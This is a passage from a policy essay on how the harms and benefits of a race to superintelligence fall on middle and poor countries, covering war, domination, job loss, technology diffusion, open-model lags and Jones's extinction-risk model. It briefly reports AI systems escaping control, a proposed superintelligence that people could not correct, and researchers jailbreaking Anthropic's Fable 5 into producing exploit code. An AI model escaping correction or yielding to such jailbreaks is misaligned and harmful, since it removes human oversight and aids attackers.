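- A superpower that can see it is losing attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a major war.
- The systems escape control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

The war would hit the superpowers first, so their shares of the harm could exceed their shares of world population. The distribution of harm would depend heavily on whether they used nuclear weapons. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, most of them necessarily in other countries, by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race could make such a war more likely even without a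 clear leader, by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions and leaving them unsure who is stronger.

Conjecture and ControlAI argue that middle powers have little influence over which outcome occurs. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the race by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be unconvincing. Nobody could say exactly which step in AI research would trigger a nuclear strike, and launching one would be suicidal.

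That leaves what the authors call the "Vassal's Wager": ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For the bet to pay off, the patron has to get there first, avoid a war, keep control of its systems and then respect its ally's sovereignty, although the ally could do nothing if it didn't. (The same authors propose a way out in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a treaty among middle powers.)

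Some invented probabilities illustrate how much of this risk falls on the ally alone. Suppose that the patron has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war if it does, and an 80 per cent chance of then keeping control. The race goes well for the patron 32 per cent of the time. If the patron would then respect its ally's sovereignty 70 per cent of the time, the race goes well for the ally about 22 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, the chance of a bad result is about 78 per cent for the ally and 68 per cent for the patron, so the patron shares most of the ally's risk.

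Domination by one state would distribute harm the most unevenly. The winning state would bear little or none of it, while the losing superpower would be among the victims. If the United States won, the harm would fall on the other 96 per cent of the world's people, including the Chinese, and their share of the harm would average 1.04 times their share of the population. If China won, the ratio for everyone else would be about 1.2. A middle power's share of the harm would barely change, while the winner's would drop to almost nothing, and that drop would make the winner want a laxer limit.

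Even citizens of the country that wins a race to superintelligence might be harmed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) includes damage to liberal democracy among the risks of an American race to superintelligence, along with great-power war and loss of control. If a small group in Washington used the technology to escape the control of elections and courts, it would dominate most Americans too.

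All of this depends on superintelligence being possible and on AI research speeding itself up enough to make a lead permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes deep disagreement about what AI development will bring, and says the uncertainty may end only after international tensions are beyond repair. A government could therefore start a preventive war because it fears its rival is about to build superintelligence, even if superintelligence is impossible. The race is also an assumption. The same paper cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the United States and China were not yet in a real race, and Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which either superpower would do better to pause.

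Conjecture and ControlAI researchers offer no detailed forecast of what would happen if AI progress leveled off earlier, but they list dangers such as mass manipulation of the public and new weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. They expect democracies and middle powers to be more vulnerable than others.

### Bargaining with the likely winner

An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, also warns of domination and recommends a strategy close to the Vassal's Wager. It predicts that American companies will build superintelligence and that the United States will dominate the world economy, perhaps producing 99 per cent of its output. But the United States needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. The essay therefore argues that middle powers should help the United States in return for lasting access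 to its best models, and be willing to take their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if it refuses.

Bargaining of this sort has some precedent. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to secure advanced models and a place in American data-centre plans, and calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". However, the Emirates made this deal while the United States still wanted their money and electricity, so the deal is not evidence of how a superpower with superintelligence would treat a partner it no longer needed.

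Forethought accepts that middle powers lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so it wants them to use that leverage early. The threat to side with China is also weaker than it looks, because carrying it out would help China win, and a victorious China could dominate Japan or Britain just as easily. A later proposal, that allies should be able to destroy American data centres if Washington cuts off their access, comes close to the preventive attack that Conjecture and ControlAI fear.

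As a back-up, Forethought wants superintelligence designed to refuse to help any country crush another. Americans could still become as rich as they liked, and people elsewhere could be rich in absolute terms and live free of American interference. That would remove much of the harm of domination without limiting capability. But Forethought acknowledges that the refusal would bind the United States only if Americans couldn't retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one. People who worry about loss of control want to avoid building a system that nobody can correct. If its designers had made a mistake, everyone would suffer, so the plan would reduce a danger to the rest of the world but increase one that all countries share.

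Here the two analyses really differ. Forethought calls a pause a stopgap and notes that it would be very costly if the risk of misaligned AI is low. Conjecture and ControlAI count loss of control among the three likely endings of the race. A government persuaded by Forethought would mainly want access, and one persuaded by Conjecture and ControlAI would mainly want the race stopped. (Forethought's author, who lives in Britain and admits to a bias, also concedes that stronger middle powers could make wars more likely and biological weapons harder to control.)

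### Mass job loss

Large-scale automation would hurt people who lost their jobs in California and in Manila, but California's government could do more to help its unemployed. Anton Leicht points out in *The Awareness Gap* that the United States can tax AI developers, and that Americans get AI services and the lower prices they bring by default. A middle power cannot tax the developers as easily. In his worst case, the country loses jobs that companies can move or automate from abroad, adopts little AI itself, and has too little revenue left to support the unemployed.

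The Philippines is exposed because many people there work in call centres for foreign customers. It could charge sales tax on AI services that Filipinos buy, but if an American bank replaced its Manila call centre with a model running in Virginia, the Philippines would have no sale to tax. A country where most people farm has fewer such jobs to lose. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers would also lose diplomatic leverage if companies in superpower states automated large parts of the middle powers' economies.

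Leicht wrote this as a warning and did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. Wages lost in Manila could also be counted twice. If they have already reduced the Philippines' share of the gains from AI, they should not be counted again in its share of the harm.

### Where harm exceeds population share

| Catastrophe | Non-developer states' harm compared with their population share |
|---|---|
| Extinction or lasting loss of control | Equal |
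| Severe pandemic | Higher in many poor and middle-income states, with wide variation |
| Major cyberattack | Higher where essential systems are online and poorly defended, lower where little is online |
| War between superpowers | Lower for most if it stays conventional, possibly higher if it ruins harvests worldwide |
| Domination by one superpower | Slightly higher |
| Mass job loss | Higher where many people do office work for foreign customers, lower in farming economies |

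A state's overall λ is the average of its shares across these catastrophes, weighted by how much each contributes to the world's expected harm. If extinction makes up 80 per cent of expected harm and a state bears 1.5 times its population share of the remaining harm, its overall harm share is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 1.1 times its population share. A state that did as badly in every other catastrophe as Peru did in the Covid-19 pandemic would reach only about 1.7 times its population share. If extinction made up 20 per cent of expected harm, the same state would reach almost 4 times.

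Extinction would kill everyone, so the more weight a government gives to it, the closer its country's share of the harm comes to its share of the world's population. The government's case for a stricter limit then depends more on how little of the benefit its country receives.

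## How far the benefits spread beyond developer states

The argument's second premise, that the gains from more capable models go mainly to developer states, is close to true of profits, but profits are only part of the gain. Suppose an accountant in Nairobi who earns $600 a month pays an American company $20 a month for a model that saves her one working day in five. The time is worth about $120 a month, so she is $100 better off. The company's profit is what remains of her $20 after it pays for chips and electricity, and the US government taxes that profit.

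A state's share of the benefits includes both the income from developing AI and the gains from using it. The developer state collects company profits, researchers' salaries and the taxes on them. Users, wherever they live, gain the difference between what a model is worth to them and what they pay for it. Some of the profit goes abroad to foreign shareholders. The Japanese group SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns on average about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies. Kenya has no such fund, so its share depends almost entirely on what its users gain.

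### How much of the value innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in a 2004 working paper that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations. He reasoned that an innovation lowers a firm's costs and the firm keeps some of the saving as extra profit, which imitators gradually compete away. He compared the extra profits of American businesses with their productivity growth from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that customers received almost all of the remaining value, mostly through lower prices.

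A simplified version of the calculation shows why imitation matters so much. Suppose an innovation is worth the same amount every year, and the innovator at first keeps a fraction φ of it. Imitation shrinks that fraction at a rate δ a year, and r is the yearly discount rate. The innovator's share of the total value is then

φr/(r + δ).

If the innovator starts with half of the value and r is 5 per cent, it ends up with 10 per cent of the total when δ is 20 per cent and 25 per cent when δ is 5 per cent. If rivals halve its share every four months, it ends up with about 1 per cent.

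Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 per cent is an average over a whole economy, most of which was more competitive than frontier AI. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they buy their chips from even fewer suppliers, so the AI industry could keep a much larger share. But cheaper imitations of frontier models have appeared within months, which is faster than was usual in the industries he studied. A share of 5 to 20 per cent for developers and their suppliers seems a reasonable guess, though the true share could be lower or higher. Even if the industry kept 22 per cent, ten times Nordhaus's figure, users would get the other 78 per cent of the value. Profits alone therefore cannot make non-developer states' shares of the benefits very low. Their shares would be very low only if people there used AI much less than Americans do, or got less out of it.

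People outside developer states could also find themselves competing with AI rather than buying it. If a model replaces a Manila call centre that serves an American bank, the bank is the user, and its owners and customers get the gain. Nordhaus's estimate is reassuring about people who buy AI, but it doesn't cover the losses of people who compete with it.

### How long earlier technologies took to spread

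For most of the past two centuries, new technologies reached poor countries late, and people there used them less. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured both effects for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They defined adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and intensity as how much the country then uses it, adjusted for the size of its economy.

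The average adoption lag was 42 years, but it shrank over time, and faster in poor countries than in rich ones. Intensity of use in non-Western countries averaged 47 per cent of the Western level, and this gap, unlike the lag, was wider for newer technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
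| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The averages in the table include Western countries, so the non-Western figures are lower than these averages. The measure adjusts for income, so the gap in use per person is larger than the table shows. A country with a tenth of the Western income per head and 47 per cent of the Western intensity would use about a twentieth as much per person.

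AI models arrive over the internet and run on someone else's hardware, so the adoption lag has almost disappeared for anyone with a connection and permission to use them. How intensively countries use the models is a better guide to how the gains will spread than how early they get them. From 1820 to 2000, the ratio of average income in Western countries to that in other countries rose from 1.9 to 7.2, and Comin and Mestieri attribute about three-quarters of the increase to differences in how technology spread. After 1900, the gap widened mostly because of unequal use rather than late arrival.

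If AI follows the same pattern, a typical non-Western country might gain about half as much as the United States in proportion to its income. This inference is loose because the paper does not try to explain why use diverged, so it cannot show whether the same obstacles would limit a technology people can use by talking to their phones. Extending the paper's trend to a technology invented in 2022 would give an intensity of use of only about 20 per cent, but the trend predicts less internet use than the paper finds, and the paper's simulations hold intensity constant after 1983.

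### Who uses AI so far

AI use in 2025 showed a similar gap between rich and poor countries, with some large exceptions. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the global North and 14.1 per cent in the global South used generative AI in the second half of that year. Use was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 64 per cent, and Singapore, at 61 per cent. The United States ranked twenty-fourth, at 28 per cent. A rich country can therefore have a higher rate of AI use than the United States without having a frontier developer.

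The poorest countries are much further behind. World Bank researchers estimated in 2025 that about 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with less than 1 per cent in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries were online, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Anthropic's usage data from 2025 show a similar pattern. Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while India's was about a quarter of its population share and Nigeria's about a fifth. These figures leave out much AI use, such as free assistants inside messaging apps, and Claude's users are unusually likely to be programmers.

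User counts are also a poor measure of how much people gain. A software engineer who runs agents all day and a teenager who asks for a joke each count as one user. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), economists at the International Monetary Fund tried to estimate gains directly, based on each country group's share of economic activity that AI can help with, its preparedness to adopt AI, and its access to data and technology. The estimated growth effect in advanced economies was more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrowed the difference but did not close it.

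Part of the IMF's gap would remain even if Malawi had perfect access to frontier models, because a chatbot does less for an economy based on farming than for one based on banking and software. The United Nations Development Programme was more hopeful about the absolute size of the gains, estimating in late 2025 that AI could add about two percentage points to yearly growth in Asia and the Pacific, but it warned that inequality between countries there could grow. The region includes China, a developer state, so the figure does not isolate the gains to non-developer states. Neither organisation was modelling AI that replaces most human researchers. If that happens, income could depend much more on owning AI systems and much less on using a chatbot at work.

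### The price of a given capability

Price strongly affects how intensively poorer countries use AI, because people there have less to spend. For any fixed level of capability, the price has dropped very fast. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Stanford HAI's 2025 index found that a model matching GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. For a student using two million tokens a year, the annual bill would have fallen from $40 to 14 cents. Epoch AI's 2025 measurements found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

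The best model at any given time has not become cheap in the same way. Newer systems often work through a problem at length before they answer, so one task can take many more tokens. Computing capacity may also run short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage would probably affect poorer users first, because they can pay least.

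### How far open models trail closed ones

*Open-weight models* are models whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with enough chips can run them. They set a minimum for what a non-developer state can get, because nobody can easily take back a published model. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag has grown slightly.

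Four months is probably a low estimate of the practical gap. The newsletter Interconnects says the lag on the same index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It adds that the underlying tests use simple, standard set-ups rather than the coding tools that developers now train their models to use. Tests that developers cannot see in advance have tended to show longer lags than public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning with photos of IKEA furniture, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

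Benchmarks also don't directly measure useful work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone used R1 for anything economically valuable. By August 2026, however, it says the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If that is right, a firm in Lagos that could not buy a frontier model would still have had most of what programmers elsewhere were paying for.

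The remaining months matter more for some uses than others. A teacher preparing lessons loses little by using last spring's model. Leicht argues that firms with slightly weaker AI could lose whole markets to rivals, and compares this to financial trading, where companies spend heavily to save microseconds. He also worries about defence, because attackers may have near-frontier models that they stole or jailbroke. (*Jailbreaking* a model means getting around the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.) Being behind is therefore especially harmful in cyber capabilities, where the lag is longer.

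Open models also depend on decisions made in developer states. GLM and Kimi come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing their best models once foreign users relied on them. Leicht doubts that American companies will fill the gap, since it is hard to earn much from a highly capable model after giving it away. And a country without its own chips has to rent them to run an open model, which can be expensive.

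### The June 2026 access cut

A state can lose benefits it already has if another government cuts off its access. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals.

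Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that the order was by several accounts the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

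The government's letter did not describe its security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but if its tests were sound, the order took a useful model away from foreign users while attackers could still get the same capability from other models.

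On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

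The order came days after Anthropic gave Indian companies early access. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*, in the Financial Express, places the order within a longer quarrel between the company and the Trump administration, which began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Whether or not the quarrel influenced the order, Indian users had no part in the events that led to it and no say in when it would end.

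The direct loss was small. Suppose that the best models provide 30 per cent of a country's gains from AI, and cheaper models that remain available provide the rest. The country would then lose about 1.6 per cent of a year's gains if it went without the best models for 19 days, and 30 per cent of each year's gains if it lost them permanently. Americans also lost access for most of the period, so the order mainly reduced the world's total gains and barely changed each country's share. A later order could change the shares much more if developers could by then check users' nationality and keep serving Americans.

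### Three ways to lose access

Leicht separates three risks that countries run when they import AI:

- Prices rise, or the seller offers a weaker model than before. A country can protect itself by making it easy to switch between suppliers.
- Supply runs short, perhaps because developers want their chips for training or for customers at home. No country can stockpile AI as it stockpiles oil, so the best protection is to buy from data centres in several places.
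- A foreign government or company cuts access off entirely. Countries can keep secure data centres for essential services and help an allied developer such as Mistral survive as a fallback, but running a whole economy that way would be ruinously expensive.

He concludes that ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for something so important, and that middle powers should offer sites and energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. That advice suits Norway or the Gulf states, but Malawi has little to offer in such a deal and cannot afford to keep a partly idle national data centre as insurance. The risk of losing access therefore probably widens the gap between rich and poor non-developer states, even if no government singles out the poor ones.

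### When the benefit share falls

The speed of progress and the gap between the best models and the cheap ones determine how much access is worth. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie call this gap the "frontier premium" and combine the two variables into four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of the rest. One company or a few develop very advanced systems that others cannot easily copy. They prevent *distillation*, the practice of training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The American government has strong reasons to restrict the best models, especially those with military uses, and other countries have poor substitutes. If the best models provided 80 per cent of a country's gains rather than 30, permanently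 losing access to them would remove 80 per cent of those gains. For most non-developer states, β falls furthest in this scenario.

If progress is fast but the gap stays small, good models are available almost everywhere, and countries differ mainly in how quickly their firms, schools and hospitals can reorganise around them. Judging by history, richer countries would do this sooner. If progress is slow but the gap is large, other countries depend on the leaders but have more time to bargain or build alternatives. Slow progress with a small gap is the most favourable case for β outside developer states, because models are cheap and poorer countries have years to catch up in using them.

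The variables also interact. A four-month lag means little if models improve slowly, but if progress doubles in speed, the same lag produces twice the difference in capability. In general capability, 2026 looks closer to the small-gap scenarios, since open models follow within months. Cyber capabilities look more like the beginning of Chokepoint World, because the lag is longer and the strongest models go first to vetted customers. Governments would set capability limits around dangerous abilities like these, so β for the next step near a limit is probably lower than β for AI as a whole.

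### What a cap on the frontier would cost other countries

A worldwide cap on frontier models would probably hold back AI users in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia, even though few people there use those models, because open models lag the frontier by only months. If a cap froze the frontier for three years, open models that were four months behind would improve for four more months, reach the cap and stop. Their users would lose 32 of the 36 months of progress, or 89 per cent. With a lag of seven months, they would lose 81 per cent. If AI had instead spread with a lag of 42 years, the average for technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data, the same cap would not have affected them for decades.

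Premise 2 is therefore weakest where imitation is fastest. People who use open models get new capabilities a few months after Silicon Valley does, so a pause there would soon affect them too. How much they would lose depends on how much they use AI, and two other effects reduce the loss.

A capability cap stops models from improving, but people can still start using existing ones. In a country where 5 per cent of workers use AI, most of the gain available over the next few years could come from reaching the other 95 per cent with current models. Electricity, internet connections and training would be more useful there than a better model. The United Arab Emirates, where most working-age people already use AI, has less to gain from wider adoption and would lose more under a cap. Still, countries with low adoption could also gain from better models. A better model might understand Yoruba well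 or run on a cheap phone, since developers often make small models by distilling large ones. Better models could also benefit people who never use them, for example through a new drug.

A cap would also let everyone else catch up with the leaders. After four to seven months, a company in Warsaw that could rent the chips would have a model as good as any in California. If Leicht is right that small differences in capability decide who wins a market, countries that are behind would gain from this. Their gain would come at someone else's expense, though, so it gives Poland a reason to prefer the cap but doesn't make the world better off.

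How much users lose also depends on the kind of limit. Anthropic trained a new filter to bring Fable back, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also rejects more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and an older model answers those instead. A programmer in Nairobi loses some convenience under a condition like this, whereas a cap on general capability would deny her every later improvement in the model.

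### A range for the benefit share

Benefit and harm are easier to compare if benefit is measured as the percentage by which AI raises a state's income. *Pass-through*, written s, is a non-developer state's percentage gain divided by a developer state's. At s = 0.5, a policy that raises American incomes by 10 per cent raises that state's incomes by 5 per cent. If a 1 per cent rise counts equally for everyone, a state's share of the benefit is its share of world population multiplied by its pass-through, divided by the world's average pass-through.

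For rich non-developer states, s is probably between 0.5 and 1. Singapore and the Emirates use AI more than the United States does, but lost access and foreign competition could reduce the gains to well below the American level. For middle-income states, s seems to be between 0.25 and 0.8, a range centered near the historical average of about 0.5. For low-income states, it might be between 0.1 and 0.5. The IMF's result makes a value above 0.5 unlikely, and the value could be far lower because so few people in these countries are online.

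| Type of state | Share of world population (%) | Pass-through (s) | β if AI spreads badly (%) | β if AI spreads well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer states | 21 | 1 | 50 | 25 |
| Rich non-developer states | 12 | 0.5–1 | 14 | 14 |
| Middle-income non-developer states | 58 | 0.25–0.8 | 34 | 55 |
| Low-income states | 9 | 0.1–0.5 | 2 | 5 |

These ranges are judgements based on the assumption that China gains as much as the United States. Rich non-developer states have about the same β in both cases because everyone else's gains fall along with theirs. Their share of the benefit is also slightly larger than their share of the world's population. If their share of the harm equals their population share, they have no reason under this argument to want a stricter limit than the one that is best for the world. They would still want a stricter limit than developer states do if AI did not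 spread widely.

The two-bloc example uses invented curves, under which the best limit for the world is 1. Middle-income states would choose a limit between 0.59 and 0.95, and low-income states would choose one between 0.24 and 0.6. Developer states would choose 2.4 if AI spread badly and 1.2 if it spread well. So the conclusion clearly holds for the poorest countries. For large middle-income countries such as India and Brazil, it depends mostly on whether AI spreads well.

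In dollars, non-developer states together would receive roughly 35 to 55 per cent of the gains. Low-income states would receive under half of 1 per cent, mainly because a 1 per cent raise adds few dollars to a poor person's income. In an extreme Chokepoint World, the shares could fall below all of these ranges. If Forethought's forecast of American dominance came true, other countries might still become richer, but their share of the new income would be close to zero.

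## How income changes the risk a country should accept

An extra $1,000 a year would pay for medicine and school fees in Malawi, while many households in California would hardly notice it. A poor country may therefore have good reason to accept more danger from AI than a rich one, if AI would raise its income. In that case, the poorest non-developer states could want looser limits than the United States, even though a catastrophe would hurt them just as badly.

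The two-bloc model leaves out this effect. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, includes it in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which models how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. Jones considers humanity as a whole, but his answer depends on how rich people are, so it differs between countries.

### Jones's condition

In Jones's simplest model, people choose how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. If consumption per person starts at c₀, survivors end up with c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that anyone survives is e^(−δT). Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume c every year forever.

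Let u(c) be the utility of living for a year at consumption c, with death counting as zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to

e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T. Running the AI a little longer costs δ·u(c) in expected utility, because everyone might die. It also brings a gain of g·c·u′(c), because survivors are richer, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Going on is worthwhile while the cost is no greater than the gain. Dividing both by c·u′(c) gives

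δ·v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)).

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's own consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from the usual estimate that a 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million. That is $250,000 for each of the 40 remaining years, or about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI brought growth of 10 per cent a year, Americans should therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 10/6, or 1.67 per cent, a year. A country that accepts a higher risk for the same growth would run the AI for longer, which corresponds to a looser capability limit.

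### How the answer depends on risk aversion

The value of life changes as people get richer, and the speed of that change depends on risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. When γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Jones uses the standard utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1,

and picks the constant ū so that v equals 6 at today's American consumption. The table gives his results for 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, with c = 1 standing for American consumption today.

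| γ | v(c) | Best running time (years) | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 54.6 | 33 |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 |

In Jones's model, γ sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would raise a year's utility only from 6 to 7, so they stop using AI much sooner. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they never start, whatever γ is, because the risk multiplied by a year's utility (2 × 6 = 12) exceeds the 10 per cent growth rate. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration, and 10 per cent growth is about five times the American average of the past 150 years.

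He also assumes that the economy doesn't grow unless the AI is running. An online post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, instead assumes 2 per cent annual growth without AI. In the case where this change matters most, it cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

Comparisons between countries should therefore count only the growth that AI adds. If India would grow at 6 per cent without AI and the United States at 2 per cent, and AI raised both to 10 per cent, India would gain 4 percentage points and the United States 8. Poor countries that are already catching up quickly have less reason to accept the risk than their poverty alone would give them.

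### Two countries with different incomes

Jones notes that people in the poorest countries "would be more willing to undertake gambles with their lives" to reach much higher living standards, as would poor people in the United States. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his research institute, SIEPR, he explains that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to the poor.

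He does not work out what happens when the poor country also gets less of the growth. The argument below extends his condition to that case and is not one of his results.

Suppose both countries face the same extinction risk. AI brings growth of g to the developer state and s·g to the non-developer state, where s is the pass-through. The developer state accepts a yearly risk of up to g/v(developer), and the non-developer state accepts up to s·g/v(non-developer). The non-developer state is therefore stricter only if

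s < v(non-developer) / v(developer).

Take γ = 1 and a country with a tenth of American consumption. Its v is 6 + ln 0.1, or about 3.7, so it is stricter than the United States only if s is below 0.62. With g at 10 per cent, the limits are:

| Country | Highest acceptable yearly risk (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.67 |
| Country at a tenth of US consumption, s = 1 | 2.70 |
| The same country, s = 0.5 | 1.35 |

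The break-even point is very low in dollars. Growth of 10 per cent gives an American another $4,000 a year. At the break-even pass-through of 0.62, it gives someone living on $4,000 a year another $246. So the poor country should accept more risk than the United States once each of its people receives more than about 6 cents for every dollar an American receives.

The disagreement could be large. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, Americans would never start the AI. The poorer country with full pass-through would run it for 13 years, until its consumption reached 37 per cent of today's American level, and would accept a total extinction risk of 23 per cent. With half the pass-through, the poorer country wouldn't start the AI either.

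The comparison also depends on which country develops the AI. Suppose Chinese consumption is a fifth of the American level. China's v is then 4.4 and it accepts a yearly risk of 2.28 per cent, so the poorer country is stricter than China whenever the pass-through s is below 0.84. At a pass-through of 0.7, the poorer country would want a tighter limit than China but a looser one than the United States. Norway or Singapore would be stricter than China even with full pass-through.

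The same formula can account for unequal harm. If people in the poorer country were one and a half times as likely as Americans to die in a catastrophe, the break-even pass-through would rise from 0.62 to 0.92.

Income also changes the effect of paying a country to sign a treaty. In the two-bloc model, a fixed payment does not change the country's preferred limit. Here, if a payment doubled consumption from a tenth to a fifth of the American level, the highest risk the country would accept at full pass-through would fall from 2.70 to 2.28 per cent, because its people would have more to lose.

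### Where the formula breaks down

A higher γ seems to make the objection stronger, but Jones's calibration with γ = 2 has absurd implications for poorer countries. Under it, a country at half of American consumption has a v of 2.5, so it is stricter than the United States only if s is below 0.42. But v falls to zero at a seventh of American consumption and is negative below that, which would mean that most people in the world's poorer countries would be better off dead. We therefore cannot use this calibration to draw any conclusions about Kenya or Malawi.

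It fails earlier. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that v should not fall below 1. Someone who dies loses the year's consumption along with everything else, so a year of life must be worth at least that much. With γ = 2, v drops below 1 at 29 per cent of American consumption, and with γ = 3 at 48 per cent. With γ = 1, it stays above 1 until consumption is less than a hundredth of the American level.

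Rosen's minimum also limits the objection. If v is 6 in the United States and at least 1 everywhere else, a country with a pass-through below one sixth must be stricter than the United States, however poor it is.

### What people pay for safety in rich and poor countries

Economists have estimated how the value of life varies with income, so these figures can be checked without choosing a value for γ. The estimates usually start from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the *value of a statistical life*, and its *income elasticity* is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 per cent.

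Since v is the value of life relative to consumption, it varies roughly as income to the power (elasticity − 1). If the elasticity is 1, people in Malawi and the United States value a year of life at the same multiple of their consumption. The break-even pass-through is then 1, so any shortfall in growth makes the non-developer state stricter. An elasticity above 1 lowers the break-even, and one below 1 raises it.

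The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, part of a 2025 review of 276 studies from 49 countries, puts the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) at 1.0 to 1.1 in models that mostly compare countries. Its separate estimates for low- and middle-income groups ranged from 1.16 to 2.14, but varied a lot with the method. Viscusi and Masterman found a similar pattern in *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* (2017). Their elasticity was 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States, just above 1 in other countries, and higher among people with lower incomes.

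The low American elasticities do not hold in poor countries. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* reports that researchers who applied them there called the results "nonsensical". An elasticity of 0.5 would imply that someone with 3 per cent of American income values a year of life at about 35 times their yearly consumption.

Very high elasticities have the opposite problem of producing values that are too low. *Economics in “Global Health 2035”* tested elasticities of 1.5 and 2.0, which reduced the value of a year of life in low- and middle-income countries to 0.6 and 0.2 times yearly income per person. Both figures are below Rosen's minimum.

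These estimates fit a γ of 1 much better than a γ of 2. In Jones's model, the income elasticity of the value of life is γ + 1/v. At American incomes, that is 1.17 when γ is 1 and 2.17 when γ is 2. Between the United States and a country with a tenth of its consumption, a γ of 1 is equivalent to an elasticity of about 1.2. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) reports that the World Bank has used the same figure for low- and middle-income countries.

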